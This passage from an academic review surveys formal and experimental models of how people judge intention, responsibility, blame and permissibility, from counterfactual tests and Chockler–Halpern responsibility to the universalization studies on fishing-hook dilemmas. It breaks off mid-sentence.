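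Suppose the bomber has two insurance policies, and either payout alone would be reason enough for him to plant the bomb. Removing one payout would not change his plan, so testing each payout separately implies that he intends neither. The definition therefore tests sets of outcomes. His plan would change only if both payouts were removed, so he intends both.

The answer can also depend on which alternative the person is comparing the act with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a philanthropist, Daniel, who values schools and clinics equally. Program 1 supports five schools and four clinics, and program 2 supports two schools and five clinics. Each has an overhead of 1, so they are worth 8 and 6 to him, and he chooses program 1. If the number of schools were fixed at five whatever he did, program 2 would be worth 9 and he would switch to it. If the number of clinics were fixed at four instead,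 program 2 would be worth only 5 and he would stay with program 1. By the test, he then intends to support schools but not clinics, which seems wrong. Comparing program 1 with doing nothing gives the right answer, that he intends to support both, because he would do nothing only if both numbers were fixed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore let the modeller choose the alternatives. They suggest including the default and sometimes the act that society regards as moral, but admit that people may disagree about the right choice.

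Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found another problem with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. It can imply that people intend outcomes they do not believe they can influence. In the repaired version, an agent intends an outcome if some other act would become just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. The test applies only to situations in which the agent's own act determines whether the outcome occurs. For example, if a spy sends a signal to lure a submarine into a minefield, but the signal fails to arrive and the submarine happens to go there anyway, the spy did not intentionally cause that.

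This version also suggests an experiment in which a researcher guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent stops working towards it. Ward and colleagues use this test to assess the intentions of reinforcement-learning agents and language models, whose utilities nobody can observe directly. The test requires the agent to adapt well to the change, because an agent that carries on out of habit would appear not to have intended the outcome.

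### People who plan badly

An onlooker who uses the 2015 model assumes that people choose the plan that best satisfies their desires, apart from some random variation in how they value each outcome. But real people panic and overlook things. In the example with Hank and the strangers, if 30% of well-meaning people would throw the switch by mistake in the confusion, instead of 5%, the probability that Hank wanted the two dead falls from 51% to 15%.

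Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, describe in more detail how plans go wrong. Their simulated agent can make mistakes at three levels:

- It can temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, such as spelling "paer" instead of "pear".
- It thinks only a limited number of steps ahead, acts on that partial plan, and then plans again.
- It occasionally performs an action it did not plan, such as dropping a block.

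The onlooker inverts this model with Bayes' rule, as in ordinary inverse planning. In one experiment, participants watched an agent in a maze with three gems, some behind locked doors, and keys that each worked only once. In one animation, the agent used its key on the first of two doors in front of a red gem without first collecting the other keys, and so locked itself out. Participants recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, although they could see that it would never reach the gem. The standard model, in which the agent plans perfectly but sometimes slips, gave more probability to a yellow gem, because that was the only one the agent could still reach without a key.

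Across 16 animations, the new model's inferences had a correlation of 0.87 with the average judgments of 18 people. It did best when the agent planned badly, but slightly worse than simpler models when the agent only took a few false steps. The experiments involved gems and words, so they show that people allow for bad planning when they infer goals, but not that they excuse harm because of it. Kleiman-Weiner suggests testing moral judgments with a trolley network that has too many branches for anyone to find the best route in time. If people forgive someone who picks a decent route instead of the best one, the gap in the permissibility rule should be measured against the routes that person had time to consider.

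### Side effects that people call intentional

The most serious challenge comes from a finding by the philosopher Joshua Knobe. He asked people about a company chairman who approves a new program to increase profits, knowing that it will harm the environment and not caring either way. Most people say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. But if the program will help the environment, and he is just as indifferent, most people deny that he helped it intentionally.

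The counterfactual test gives the same result in both cases, because the chairman still approves the program when the environmental effect is removed from the diagram. The test therefore classifies the effect as unintended, whether it is good or bad. If people call an effect intentional because it is bad, then moral judgment influences judgments of intention, and a model that calculates intention before permissibility has the order at least partly wrong.

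One reply is that the questions mislead people. *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* reports that when people can choose between several descriptions, they rarely call a harmful side effect intentional and instead say that the agent brought it about knowingly. *Understanding Side-Effect Intentionality Asymmetries (2020)* adds that people interpret questions about intentional helping more literally than questions about intentional harming. If this reply is right, the problem would have little effect on the 2015 data, because participants in that experiment said whether the agent threw the switch "in order to" kill, which is a question about his purpose.

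Another reply is that "intentionally" means something different from what the counterfactual test measures. Quillien and German (2021) argue in *A simple definition of 'intentionally'* that people think someone did something intentionally to the extent that their attitude towards it caused it. An onlooker expects a normal person to object to harming the environment. If the chairman had objected strongly enough, he would have rejected the program, so his indifference affected the outcome. In the version where the program helps the environment, an onlooker expects him to welcome the benefit. He would still have approved the program if he had welcomed it, so his indifference didn't affect the outcome.

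Both accounts are counterfactual. The 2015 model removes the harm and keeps the chairman as he is, while Quillien and German keep the harm and change how he feels about it. In one of their studies, judgments of whether the agent's attitude caused the side effect showed the same asymmetry as judgments of intentionality. Proft, Dieball and Rakoczy (2019) also found that changing the attitude people expected the agent to have changed their judgments of intentionality in the predicted direction. The effect appeared even with some norms that only describe what people usually do, which moral disapproval alone cannot easily explain.

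The causal account also explains why people can judge that someone intended an outcome but not the means that produced it. In one example, Joan wants to kill Bill and pulls a lever that opens one of ten boxes at random. Only box eight contains poison. It opens, and Bill dies. People tend to say that she killed him intentionally but did not open box eight intentionally. The 2015 definition counts both as intended, because she would have no reason to pull the lever if box eight could not open. Quillien points out in *Luck and intentional action* that if Joan had not wanted Bill dead, she would have left the lever alone and he would have lived. If she had wanted to open box three instead, she would still have pulled the lever, and box eight might still have opened. Her desire to kill Bill therefore seems to have caused his death more strongly than any desire to open box eight caused it to open.

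Luck matters similarly when a novice marksman's wild shot hits the target. He was trying to hit it, but most people deny that he hit it intentionally. His plan was complete before he fired, whereas whether he hit the target "intentionally" depends partly on how the outcome came about. People often have to decide whether an act is allowed before anyone knows the outcome, when they have only the plan to judge.

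## Blame and responsibility as judgments about what would have happened otherwise

A small child who tries to help with the shopping usually makes it take longer. An onlooker can correctly infer that the child intends to help and still not know whether the child did, because that depends on how the trip would have gone without the child. Several models use comparisons of this kind to calculate how much an outcome was due to a person, and some then calculate blame.

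### How close someone came to making the difference

The simplest comparison asks whether the outcome would still have happened if the person had acted differently. It works for a committee that passes a motion by 6–5, because any of the six could have reversed the result. But if the vote is 11–0, no single member could have changed anything, so the test implies that nobody caused the motion to pass. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, ask instead how much else would have had to change before the person's act became decisive:

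$$\text{responsibility} = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

Here $k$ is the smallest number of changes needed to make the outcome depend on one member's vote. In the 6–5 vote, $k$ is 0, so each of the six members in the majority has a responsibility of 1. In the 11–0 vote, five other members would have to switch sides before one vote could decide the outcome, so $k$ is 5 and each member has a responsibility of 1/6. The members' responsibilities don't have to add up to 1.

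An act that did not cause the outcome gets a responsibility of 0. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's arrives. Suzy's responsibility is 1/2, because the shattering would have depended on her throw if Billy had not thrown. Billy's is 0, because the definition also requires a cause to work through events that actually happened, and his rock never hit the bottle. Without that requirement, the same reasoning would seem to give him 1/2 as well.

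Chockler and Halpern then define blame as the responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what they believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle has live bullets and the others have blanks, but nobody knows which. The man with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the other nine have 0, yet all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. A doctor may also be fully responsible for a death but hardly to blame if he had no idea that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. To allow for negligence, one can use the beliefs he should have had instead of those he had.

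Chockler and Halpern's notion of blame is narrower than the ordinary one because it deliberately leaves out the person's intentions and alternatives. They say that Truman was partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging whether his decision was morally reprehensible also requires considering his alternatives and their likely results.

### What it would have cost to act differently

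Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner bring in the alternatives. For a bad outcome φ, they compare the act $a$ with each alternative $a'$:

$$db(a, a', \varphi) = \delta \times \frac{N - \max(c(a') - c(a),\,0)}{N}$$

In this formula, δ is how much more likely the person thought φ was with $a$ than with $a'$, or zero if they thought it was no more likely. The cost $c$ covers effort, danger and emotional strain. $N$ is larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less they matter. The person's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value that any alternative gives.

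Suppose a man on a pier does nothing while a swimmer struggles, and he thinks she has a 90% chance of drowning. Throwing a rope would reduce that to 50% at a cost of 1, and diving in would reduce it to 10% at a cost of 8. With $N$ = 10, the rope gives 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and diving gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. His blameworthiness is the larger value, 0.36, and comes from not throwing the rope. With $N$ = 100, which gives cost less weight, the rope gives 0.40 and diving gives 0.74, so his blameworthiness comes from not risking his life by diving in. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the weight given to cost is somewhat subjective. In their example, Bob could have saved Tom only by dying himself, and people don't usually blame him for not doing so.

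The definition works poorly when several people each do enough to cause the harm. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and each knew that the other's shot would be fatal, then neither made the death any more likely. Both get a blameworthiness of 0, which is absurd. Chockler and Halpern's older definition gives each of them 1/2. One could repair the newer definition by assessing the gunmen as a pair, since together they could have spared him, but this would require a rule for dividing the blame between them.

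### Simulating the alternative

In stories about votes and rifles, the text settles what would have happened otherwise. Outside such stories people have to work it out. Gerstenberg (2024), in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, describes a model of how they do this, which he and his colleagues first developed for colliding balls. Suppose ball A hits ball B, and B rolls through a gate. To judge whether A caused this, the model does the following:

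1. It keeps everything that happened up to the point where A made a difference.
2. It removes A from the scene.
3. It runs the scene forward in a physics simulator, with small random disturbances to B's path because people can't be sure where B would have gone.
4. It repeats this many times and counts how often the outcome changes.

If B misses the gate in three out of four simulations without A, the model assigns a 75% probability to A being the cause. Across 18 animations, how strongly people agreed that A caused the outcome correlated at 0.96 with how strongly another group agreed that B would have missed without A. In some pairs of clips, the balls collided identically, but in one clip an obstacle would have stopped B anyway. People's causal judgments differed sharply within these pairs, which no theory based only on the forces in the collision can explain.

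Eye-tracking gives more direct evidence of simulation. While people were deciding whether A caused the outcome, about a quarter of their rapid eye movements landed near the path B would have taken without A, compared with 8% when they only had to say whether B went through the middle of the gate.

People also care how an outcome came about. If ball A knocks ball B into a third ball, which then rolls through the gate, people give B a fair amount of responsibility even when A would have hit the third ball anyway. The model therefore also tests whether nudging B slightly would have changed the details of the outcome.

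### What an act reveals about a person

People judge a person, unlike a ball, partly by what an act reveals about their character. *Lucky or clever?* (Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues, 2018) models this alongside the act's causal role by combining two measures. The first is how much the act changes an onlooker's expectations of the person's future performance. The second, pivotality, is how close the act came to being decisive, calculated with Chockler and Halpern's formula.

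In their first experiment, 83 people judged either goalkeepers facing penalties or game-show contestants betting on a spinner. A goalkeeper might know that a striker shoots to the right 80% of the time, jump left anyway and save the ball. Participants gave goalkeepers more credit for such unexpected saves than for expected ones. But they gave contestants less credit for winning a bet on the unlikely colour than for winning one on the likely colour. When goalkeepers or contestants failed, participants blamed them more if they had chosen the less likely option.

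The model attributes the difference to how plausible skill is in each case. Suppose an onlooker thinks that 30% of goalkeepers can read a striker, 60% go by his record and 10% misread him. With the level of randomness the researchers fitted to their data, a save on the 20% side raises the probability that this goalkeeper can read strikers from 30% to 56%. A save on the 80% side raises it only to 36%. Hardly anyone can predict a spinner, so a contestant who wins on the unlikely colour looks like someone who makes bad bets and got lucky.

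*Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions* (Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea to committees. One group of 40 people rated how surprising and how important a member's vote was, and 208 others rated members' responsibility in 170 votes. The full model's predictions correlated with the responsibility ratings at 0.77. Surprise improved the predictions only slightly, since the correlation was 0.76 without it and 0.29 with surprise alone.

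The importance ratings also revealed a gap in Chockler and Halpern's formula. The formula gives a responsibility of 1 both to a lone supporter when a motion needs one vote and to each of five supporters when it needs all five, because every one of those votes is decisive. But people rated the lone supporter's vote 22 points more important on a 100-point scale. Langenhoff and colleagues therefore add a term that lowers responsibility as the number of contributing causes rises.

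Their third experiment compared a harmless policy, changing the font of government documents, with bringing back corporal punishment in schools. The analysis covered 236 people and left out those who didn't see the first policy as neutral or the second as bad.

| Policy and question | Average rating | Effect of being fully decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Font: how responsible is he? | 66 | +38 |
| Corporal punishment: how responsible is he? | 78 | +9 |
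| Corporal punishment: how wrong was his vote? | 89 | 0 |

The 9-point effect is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The last row is clearer, and shows that a member who votes for something bad does wrong whether or not his vote changes the outcome. A model of responsibility for outcomes therefore can't also serve as a model of wrongness, and probably not of permissibility either.

### Whether someone else would have done it

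A person can be decisive and still be easy to replace. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, asked people about a village where building a ship takes one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. If the carpenter had refused, the others would have been asked in turn. The probability that one of them would have stepped in is

$$\text{replaceability} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the $i$-th substitute would have been available. With three substitutes, replaceability is 0.98 if each has a 75% chance of being free and 0.58 if each has a 25% chance. The model predicts that more replaceable people get less credit.

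In each of three experiments, 50 people judged craftspeople and another 50 judged gears in a machine. The model's predictions correlated with average ratings of craftspeople at 0.99 when only the number of substitutes varied, 0.91 when their availability varied too, and 0.92 when the helper's own availability also varied. But the effects were small. A helper with four substitutes scored 63 out of 100 if all four were readily available and 70 if all four were busy. In the first experiment, 18 of the 50 people were better described by a model in which everyone who helped is equally responsible.

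People judged the gears similarly, with correlations of 0.96, 0.92 and 0.98. Since nobody thinks a gear deserves praise, "responsible" in these experiments may mean little more than "important for the result". The experiments also involved only good outcomes. Wu and Gerstenberg expect the same pattern for bad ones. They cite an experiment in which people were more willing to have a mouse killed for money when they were trading in a market, where someone else might have made the deal anyway. That experiment shows how people excuse their own actions, but others judging those actions may not accept the excuse.

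### Helping and hindering

The most complete of these models represents both intention and causal role in one simulated world. In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg (2026) showed people a grid in which a red agent tries to reach a star before time runs out. Boxes block some routes. Red cannot move them, but a blue agent can move a box once, to help or hinder red.

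The model infers blue's intention by inverse planning. It assumes that blue's reward is a multiple of red's, positive if blue wants to help and negative if it wants to hinder. To assess blue's causal role, it removes blue and runs red's plan 1,000 times, with some randomness in red's choices. Then it combines the results:

$$\text{Responsibility} = \alpha + \beta_1 \cdot \text{Intention} + \beta_2 \cdot \text{Counterfactual}$$

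*Intention* is how clearly blue wanted the outcome that occurred, and *Counterfactual* is how likely it is that the outcome would have been different without blue. Both run from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, the fitted values were α = 2.7, β₁ = 0.69 and β₂ = 0.25. If blue clearly meant to help (90) and red would almost certainly have failed without blue (95), the predicted responsibility for red's success is 2.7 + 62.1 + 23.8, or about 89. If red would probably have succeeded anyway (10), the prediction falls to 67.

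The first experiment had 30 animations and four groups of 50 participants. One group judged what blue intended, another judged whether red would have succeeded without blue, a third judged how much effort blue put in, and the fourth judged how responsible blue was. The simulation predicted the counterfactual judgments with a correlation of 0.97, and inverse planning predicted the intention judgments with a correlation of 0.93.

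The second experiment, with 150 participants and 24 animations, used cleverer agents. Red tried to work out what blue wanted, and blue could exploit this. In one animation, blue picks up a box as if to clear the way, so red heads for the gap, but blue then leaves the box where it was. Blue hinders red by misleading it, without moving anything. The correlations in this experiment were 0.94 for intentions and 0.88 for counterfactuals.

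The researchers then compared several models of the responsibility ratings:

| Model | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Intention and counterfactual | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Intention only | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Counterfactual only | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Effort and counterfactual | 0.74 | Not tested |
| Heuristic (outcome, steps taken, box moves) | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The effort model has a precedent in *Moral dynamics* (2021), in which Felix Sosa and colleagues tried to explain moral judgments about animated shapes by what viewers infer about an agent's mind and causal role, not directly by how the shapes move. Effort is useful evidence there because people judge an agent more harshly the harder it works to bring about something bad. It is less useful in the grid, where blue can work equally hard to help or to hinder. The heuristic model uses only visible features of the movement, which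 clearly aren't enough.

These correlations overstate how much of the process the model explains. The table uses other participants' average ratings of intention and counterfactuals as inputs, not the model's own calculations. It therefore shows how people combine the two judgments, while the separate correlations show how well the model predicts each one. Averaging may also hide differences between people, as it did with the fishing story. In the first experiment, the combined model best described 30 of the 50 people who rated responsibility. In the second, it best described only 14, and intention alone or the counterfactual alone better described the other 36. Wu and colleagues suggest that the second set of animations was harder to interpret, so people relied on whichever factor they felt surer about.

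In the third experiment, 100 people judged rounds in which red failed. Half of them had also seen an earlier round between the same two agents. In some earlier rounds, blue had blocked red in the same way. In others, blue had helped red succeed, but in the round being judged, red ignored the help and took another route. People who had seen the earlier round held red more responsible (73 against 44) and blue somewhat less (50 against 60).

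To predict red's responsibility, Wu and colleagues kept blue in the simulation and tested whether red would have succeeded if it had learned the right lesson about blue. These predictions correlated with people's ratings of red at 0.79, while predictions for blue, based on the usual combination of intention and counterfactual, correlated with ratings at 0.98. The researchers connect the result to victim blaming, which often starts from the thought that the victim could have acted differently.

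### Overdetermined harm and omissions

Sometimes blue tries to block red's path when another box already blocks it. Red would have failed without blue, so the counterfactual term is close to zero, yet people still hold blue responsible. The equation reproduces this because it adds the intention term to the counterfactual term, so an intention score of 90 gives a responsibility of about 65 even if blue made no difference.

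That fits the ratings, but it is an odd implication for a theory of difference-making. Taken literally, it would make someone who cursed a ship partly responsible when the ship sank in a storm. Gerstenberg and colleagues say in a note that they add the terms for simplicity, and that they would expect no responsibility if the act could not have been decisive in any situation. Multiplying the terms would give the person who cursed the ship no responsibility, but it would also give blue none. The better fix is to replace the simple removal test with Chockler and Halpern's test of whether blue's box would have mattered if the other box had not been there. Under that test, the curse still gets 0 and blue gets 1/2.

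The problem is unsolved even with balls. When A knocks a ball through the gate just before B would have done the same, people give A the highest possible rating, although the ball would have gone through without A. The test for how an outcome came about ranks A above B, but it doesn't explain why people rate A as highly as they would if B had been absent. Gerstenberg calls such cases a remaining challenge.

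For omissions, the simulation adds the missing event instead of removing an actual one. Suppose a neighbour forgets to water Alice's plants while she is away, and they die. If the model simulates him watering them, they live. But the result is the same for the postman and everyone else who could have watered them. The neighbour is different because Alice asked him, which is a fact about obligations rather than causes. Likewise, people blame a lifeguard for a drowning more than they blame a sunbather who could also swim. The simulation can therefore show whether an omission mattered, but it needs a prior list of the omissions worth simulating.

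The counterfactual account also has difficulty with bystanders. If five people watch an emergency and none helps, any one of them could have changed the outcome, so Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each a responsibility of 1. Yet people tend to feel less responsible the more bystanders there are. Langenhoff and colleagues' extra term for the number of causes predicts this, but the term doesn't follow from the counterfactual account.

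### Moral luck

Suppose two drivers run the same red light at the same speed, and one of them hits a pedestrian. Most people blame that driver more, although the two differed only in luck. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame depends only on what the drivers believed beforehand, so it is the same for both. Their measure of responsibility for the injury, however, is 1 for the driver who hit the pedestrian and 0 for the other.

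Ordinary blame seems to fall between these measures. Cushman (2008), cited by Langenhoff and colleagues, found that judgments of blame and punishment depend both on the person's mental state and on whether they caused harm, while judgments of wrongness and permissibility depend mostly on the mental state. A weighted sum of the two can produce that pattern if the weights change with the question.

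One defence of blaming drivers more when the outcome is bad is that a bad outcome is evidence of a bad driver, just as an unexpected save is evidence of a good goalkeeper. This is reasonable when an onlooker knows little about how each person drove, but it can't justify blaming one driver more than another when the onlooker knows they were equally reckless. The animations also don't establish how people judge accidents, because the blue agent nearly always intended to help or hinder.

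### Which alternatives people imagine

Countless changes in circumstances would have changed any given outcome, but people consider only a few of them. They find it easier to imagine alternatives to abnormal events than to normal ones, so they tend to see a person who breaks a norm as more of a cause. If the norm is moral, moral judgment influences causal judgment, much as it seems to influence judgments of intention in Knobe's story about the chairman.

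Modellers have mostly replied by adding norms to their models. Halpern's review *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) presents a refined definition of causation that takes into account how normal an alternative would be. These norms include what is typical and how machines are supposed to work, as well as what is right, so they needn't involve moral judgment. But a model that includes moral norms takes some of people's moral views as an input, so it can't explain where those views came from.

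It is also unclear how much the ease of imagining a different action affects judgments of responsibility. The theory of counterfactual potency calculates responsibility by multiplying how easily one can imagine the person acting differently by how likely that would have been to change the outcome. It implies that a wavering killer is more responsible than a determined one, because it's easier to imagine him changing his mind. Wu and Gerstenberg tested the theory by varying how busy the helpers were and how brittle the gears were. It predicted more responsibility for a busy craftsman, because he could easily have said no. People instead assigned somewhat more responsibility to helpers that had been readily available, though the difference was reliable only for gears. The theory's predictions correlated with average ratings at 0.63 for craftspeople and 0.12 for gears, compared with 0.92 and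 0.98 for the replacement model with a term for the helper's availability.

The psychologist Mark Alicke makes the more radical objection that strong negative feelings produce an immediate desire to blame, which then distorts how people see the facts. In his best-known example, a man speeds home and has a car accident. People are more likely to name him as its main cause if he was hurrying to hide cocaine from his parents than if he was hurrying to hide their anniversary present. His reason for speeding doesn't change what would have happened if he had driven slowly. If Alicke is right, people first decide whom to blame and then find a causal story to match, which is the reverse of the order in the models.

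A modeller can answer that the cocaine reveals something about the man's character, which these models already treat as a separate influence on responsibility. That would explain harsher judgments of responsibility, but not a change in the causal judgment. Langenhoff and colleagues' fourth experiment is better evidence for the models. In it, 50 people rated 24 committee votes on policies that ranged from harmless to very bad. Their ratings of how important a member's vote was correlated at 0.97 with how close the vote came to being decisive, but at only 0.04 with how bad they thought the policy was. However, the participants had a table of exactly who voted for what, which left little room for bias. Motivated blame should distort judgments most where the facts are vague, as they are in most quarrels and many trials.

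The models are also harder to refute because researchers can choose which alternative to consider. Wu and colleagues removed blue from the scene to judge blue, but changed red's beliefs to judge red. Both choices are sensible and fit the data. But someone who wanted to excuse blue could have asked what would have happened if red had been more careful, a question that someone who wanted to excuse red could have refused to consider. The law limits this choice by prescribing the comparison. Under one test, courts ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. Under another, they ask what a reasonable person would have done in the defendant's place. Wu and colleagues regard how ordinary people choose as a key open question. Researchers could study it by recording which alternatives people consider before asking them for a verdict, as the eye-tracking experiment did with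 balls, and then testing whether those alternatives predict whom they blame.

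## Universalization: asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do it

Many people think it is wrong not to vote in a national election, even though it is legal and rarely disgusts anyone. One vote almost never decides the result, so a model based on what would have happened otherwise gives a nonvoter hardly any responsibility for it. When asked why not voting is wrong, these people say "What if everyone did that?" Levine and colleagues built a model in which people judge an act by answering this question. People compare two imaginary worlds, one in which everyone feels forbidden to do the act and one in which everyone feels free to do it. The worse the second world is by comparison, the less permissible they find the act, even if they know that nobody else will do it.

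### Freedom to act, not the act itself

When universalizing an act, Levine and colleagues count only the interested parties, meaning the people who would do it if they felt morally free to. Counting everyone would make it wrong to become a dentist, since a society made up entirely of dentists would collapse. People already feel free to become dentists, and society survives because most of them don't want to.

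The distinction also matters for driving. If everyone in France drove on the left, the roads would be about as safe as they are now, so asking what would happen if everyone did it gives no reason to object to one driver who does it today. If everyone instead felt free to choose a side, some would choose the left and others the right, and they would crash.

People hardly need to universalize to object to that driver, though, because even one such driver is dangerous. The same is true of many other wrongs:

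| Kind of problem | Example | One person does it | Everyone does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Using a more powerful fishing hook | That person catches more and nobody loses | The fish die out |
| Aggregation | Armed robbery | One victim suffers | Each robbery adds about as much harm as the first |
| Coordination | Driving on the left in France | Other drivers are in danger | Traffic flows normally |

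A model that considers only actual consequences can explain why a single robbery is wrong, but not why it would be wrong for one person to use the hook. Levine and colleagues therefore tested their model on threshold problems.

### The fishing-hook case

Twenty people on holiday at a lake are fishing sustainably when a new hook comes on sale that would let each of them catch far more. Two users would do no harm, but more than seven would wipe out the fish by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook. He has spoken to all the others and knows that none of them will. The model gives the probability that an onlooker finds his plan acceptable as

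$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\tau\,[U(0)-U(n_i)]+b}}$$

where $U(n)$ is how well things go overall when $n$ people use the hook, and $n_i$ is the number of interested parties, here including John. As in the trolley example, τ is how strongly the difference sways the verdict and $b$ is a lean towards "unacceptable".

Suppose $U$ is 0 for up to two users, falls evenly to −1 at eight users, and stays there, ignoring the users' extra catch. If only John is interested, the two imaginary worlds are equally good and only the lean matters, so $b$ = −1.15 gives 76%. If all twenty are interested, the difference is 1, and τ = 1.39 lowers the prediction to 44%. These values were chosen to reproduce the averages from one of the experiments, so the match is no evidence for the model. But the model can then make predictions for other numbers of interested people, such as 61% for five.

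Levine and colleagues compared their model with four rivals:

- The **outcome model** asks whether one more user would make things worse than they actually are. Nobody is using the hook yet, so John does no harm, whatever the others want.
- The **pessimistic outcome model** assumes that everyone who is interested will go ahead. It is harshest on John when he might tip the balance, and lenient when nineteen others would kill off the fish without him.
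- The **rule model** asks only whether there is a rule against the hook, and there isn't one.
- The **norm model** asks how many people think using the hook is wrong. People who want the hook but won't use it presumably have a moral objection, so their number can stand in for the norm.

With the same lean and sensitivity for every model, the predictions are:

| Model | Only John interested | Five interested | All twenty interested | All twenty interested, hook harmless |
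|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalization | 76% | 61% | 44% | 76% |
| Outcome | 76% | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Pessimistic outcome | 76% | 72% | 76% | 76% |
| Rule | 76% | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Norm | 76% | 70% | 44% | 44% |

### Tests against the rivals

Study 2a compared the first and third columns. About 600 of 1,000 recruits passed the comprehension checks. They read about either the lake or similar cases involving mushrooms, birds, rabbits or clams. When nobody else was interested, 76% found John's plan acceptable. When everyone else was interested but had decided against it out of concern for the fish, 44% did. The outcome, pessimistic outcome and rule models predict no difference.

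Study 2b separated universalization from norms. All twenty people at the lake would have liked to use the hook, but everyone except John was committed to traditional fishing. Of the 250 people in the analysis, 51% accepted John's plan to use it when more than five users would destroy the fish stock, and 93% accepted it when the stock would survive any number of users. The others at the lake didn't know about the threshold, so they couldn't have been holding back because of it.

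Both results could also be explained more simply if participants objected to John free-riding, since he profits from the fish surviving only because the others hold back. Some participants did see it this way. In a separate group of 140 who read the version where everyone was interested, 56% found "because that was unfair" a convincing reason why John was wrong, while 86% found "because if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" convincing.

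Study 3 helps here, although the researchers designed it to find out whose welfare people consider, a question on which philosophers disagree. Many followers of Kant ask whether an act would defeat its own purpose if everyone did it. Using the hook would, because John wants more fish and there would soon be none. Rule utilitarians in the tradition of Marcus Singer and R. M. Hare ask how things would go for everybody. In Study 3, John therefore has a tour boat. A new motor oil would raise his profits and the fishermen's, but it would destroy the fish if too many people used it. John doesn't need the fish, so the oil would serve his purpose even if everyone used it.

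The moral-judgment part of the study analysed responses from 556 people, who read either the tour-boat story or the original one. In the tour-boat story, acceptance fell from 71% when the fishermen had no interest in the oil to 42% when they did. The fall was about as large as in the original story, so participants seem to consider everyone's welfare, as Singer and Hare did. Free-riding explains this result less well, because John gains nothing from the fishermen's restraint.

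People who break a rule that others follow allow themselves something that the others don't. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) treats this as the core of universalization, which it describes as a check on whether someone is claiming a privilege that they couldn't grant to everyone. On this reading, universalization is an agreement-based mechanism, even though the equation only adds up welfare.

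### Who universalizes

In Study 1, which tested whether people accept universalization as an explanation, 130 people (after exclusions) read 12 short stories about wrongs and marked which of four explanations they found convincing. For threshold problems such as overfishing, they endorsed "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" 77% of the time, compared with 32% for unfairness, 20% for harm and 9% for the chance to have helped more people. But they also endorsed it 52% of the time for harms such as hitting someone, where it seems irrelevant. Apparently people readily agree with the phrase. The experiments on moral grammar also showed that the reasons people give are a poor guide to what produced their judgments, so the verdicts on John are better evidence than these endorsements.

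Those verdicts suggest that universalization is common but not dominant. If everyone who doesn't universalize ignores the number of interested parties, the 32-point difference in study 2a means that about a third of participants universalized. That is close to the 27% in study 4a who changed their answers across six versions of the fishing story with different numbers of interested parties. Some participants read that the harm began after four users and the fish died out at seven, and the others read the same story with 10 and 13 in place of four and seven. Among those who changed their answers, acceptance fell most sharply at the threshold they had read about.

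Levine and colleagues fitted their equation to this 27%, or about 95 people, and the same τ and $b$ worked for both thresholds. The fit improved when they replaced the idealized $U$ with ratings from study 4b, in which part of a separate sample of 282 people estimated how the fishermen would fare (the Akaike score fell from 621 to 609; lower is better). About 15% of the raters thought that even one user would make things worse, close to the 18% in study 4a who always answered "unacceptable". Many of that 18% may therefore have been judging John by the effect they expected him to have on the lake.

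### Children

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg regarded universalization as the highest stage of moral development, which people typically reach only as adults with philosophical training. Study 5 tested 191 children aged 4 to 11 on Boston Common. In one story, Jimmy wants to take a rock from a path for his collection. Either none of the other children want one, or they all do but have decided to leave the path intact. Based on each child's answer to the first story they heard, children were more likely to say "okay" when only Jimmy was interested, and the researchers found no sign that this difference changed with age.

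The effect was small. Of the 180 children who judged both the story in which everyone wanted a rock and the one in which only one child did, 143 gave the same answer to both, 26 changed their answer in the direction the model predicts, and 11 changed it in the opposite direction. MIT News' *How we make moral decisions* nevertheless reports that most of the children thought taking a rock was wrong in the first story but permissible in the second. The study also didn't vary the threshold or include anything like the tour boat, so the children may simply have thought it unfair for Jimmy to take what the others had given up.

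### Simulated crowds and games for money

The stories in the 2020 experiments stated what would happen if many people used the hook. Outside experiments, people have to work this out for themselves. To see whether they can, Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, made 39 animations in which eight characters queue for water and one leaves the queue. The researchers then simulated what would happen if all eight took the shortest path to the water, treating one another as obstacles. One group of 50 people rated how everyone would fare if they all felt free to do this, and their average ratings correlated with the simulation at 0.84. But on the same map, their ratings varied with how things had turned out for the one character they saw leave, so they weren't relying only on imagining what the crowd would do.

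Another 49 people judged that character morally. The simulated result of everyone leaving helped to predict their judgments even after the researchers accounted for the actual effects on the others, and it was a significant predictor for 64% of individuals. That is more than twice the share in study 4a, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because these participants gave graded answers and weren't told that the others would hold back. The experiment also didn't settle how people evaluate the imagined world, because total welfare, which the 2020 model uses, predicted judgments only marginally better than the total delay people would suffer.

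Economists have looked for a similar concern in how people behave. Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, had 136 people play 18 two-player games for money. Apart from terms for disliking inequality, their model is

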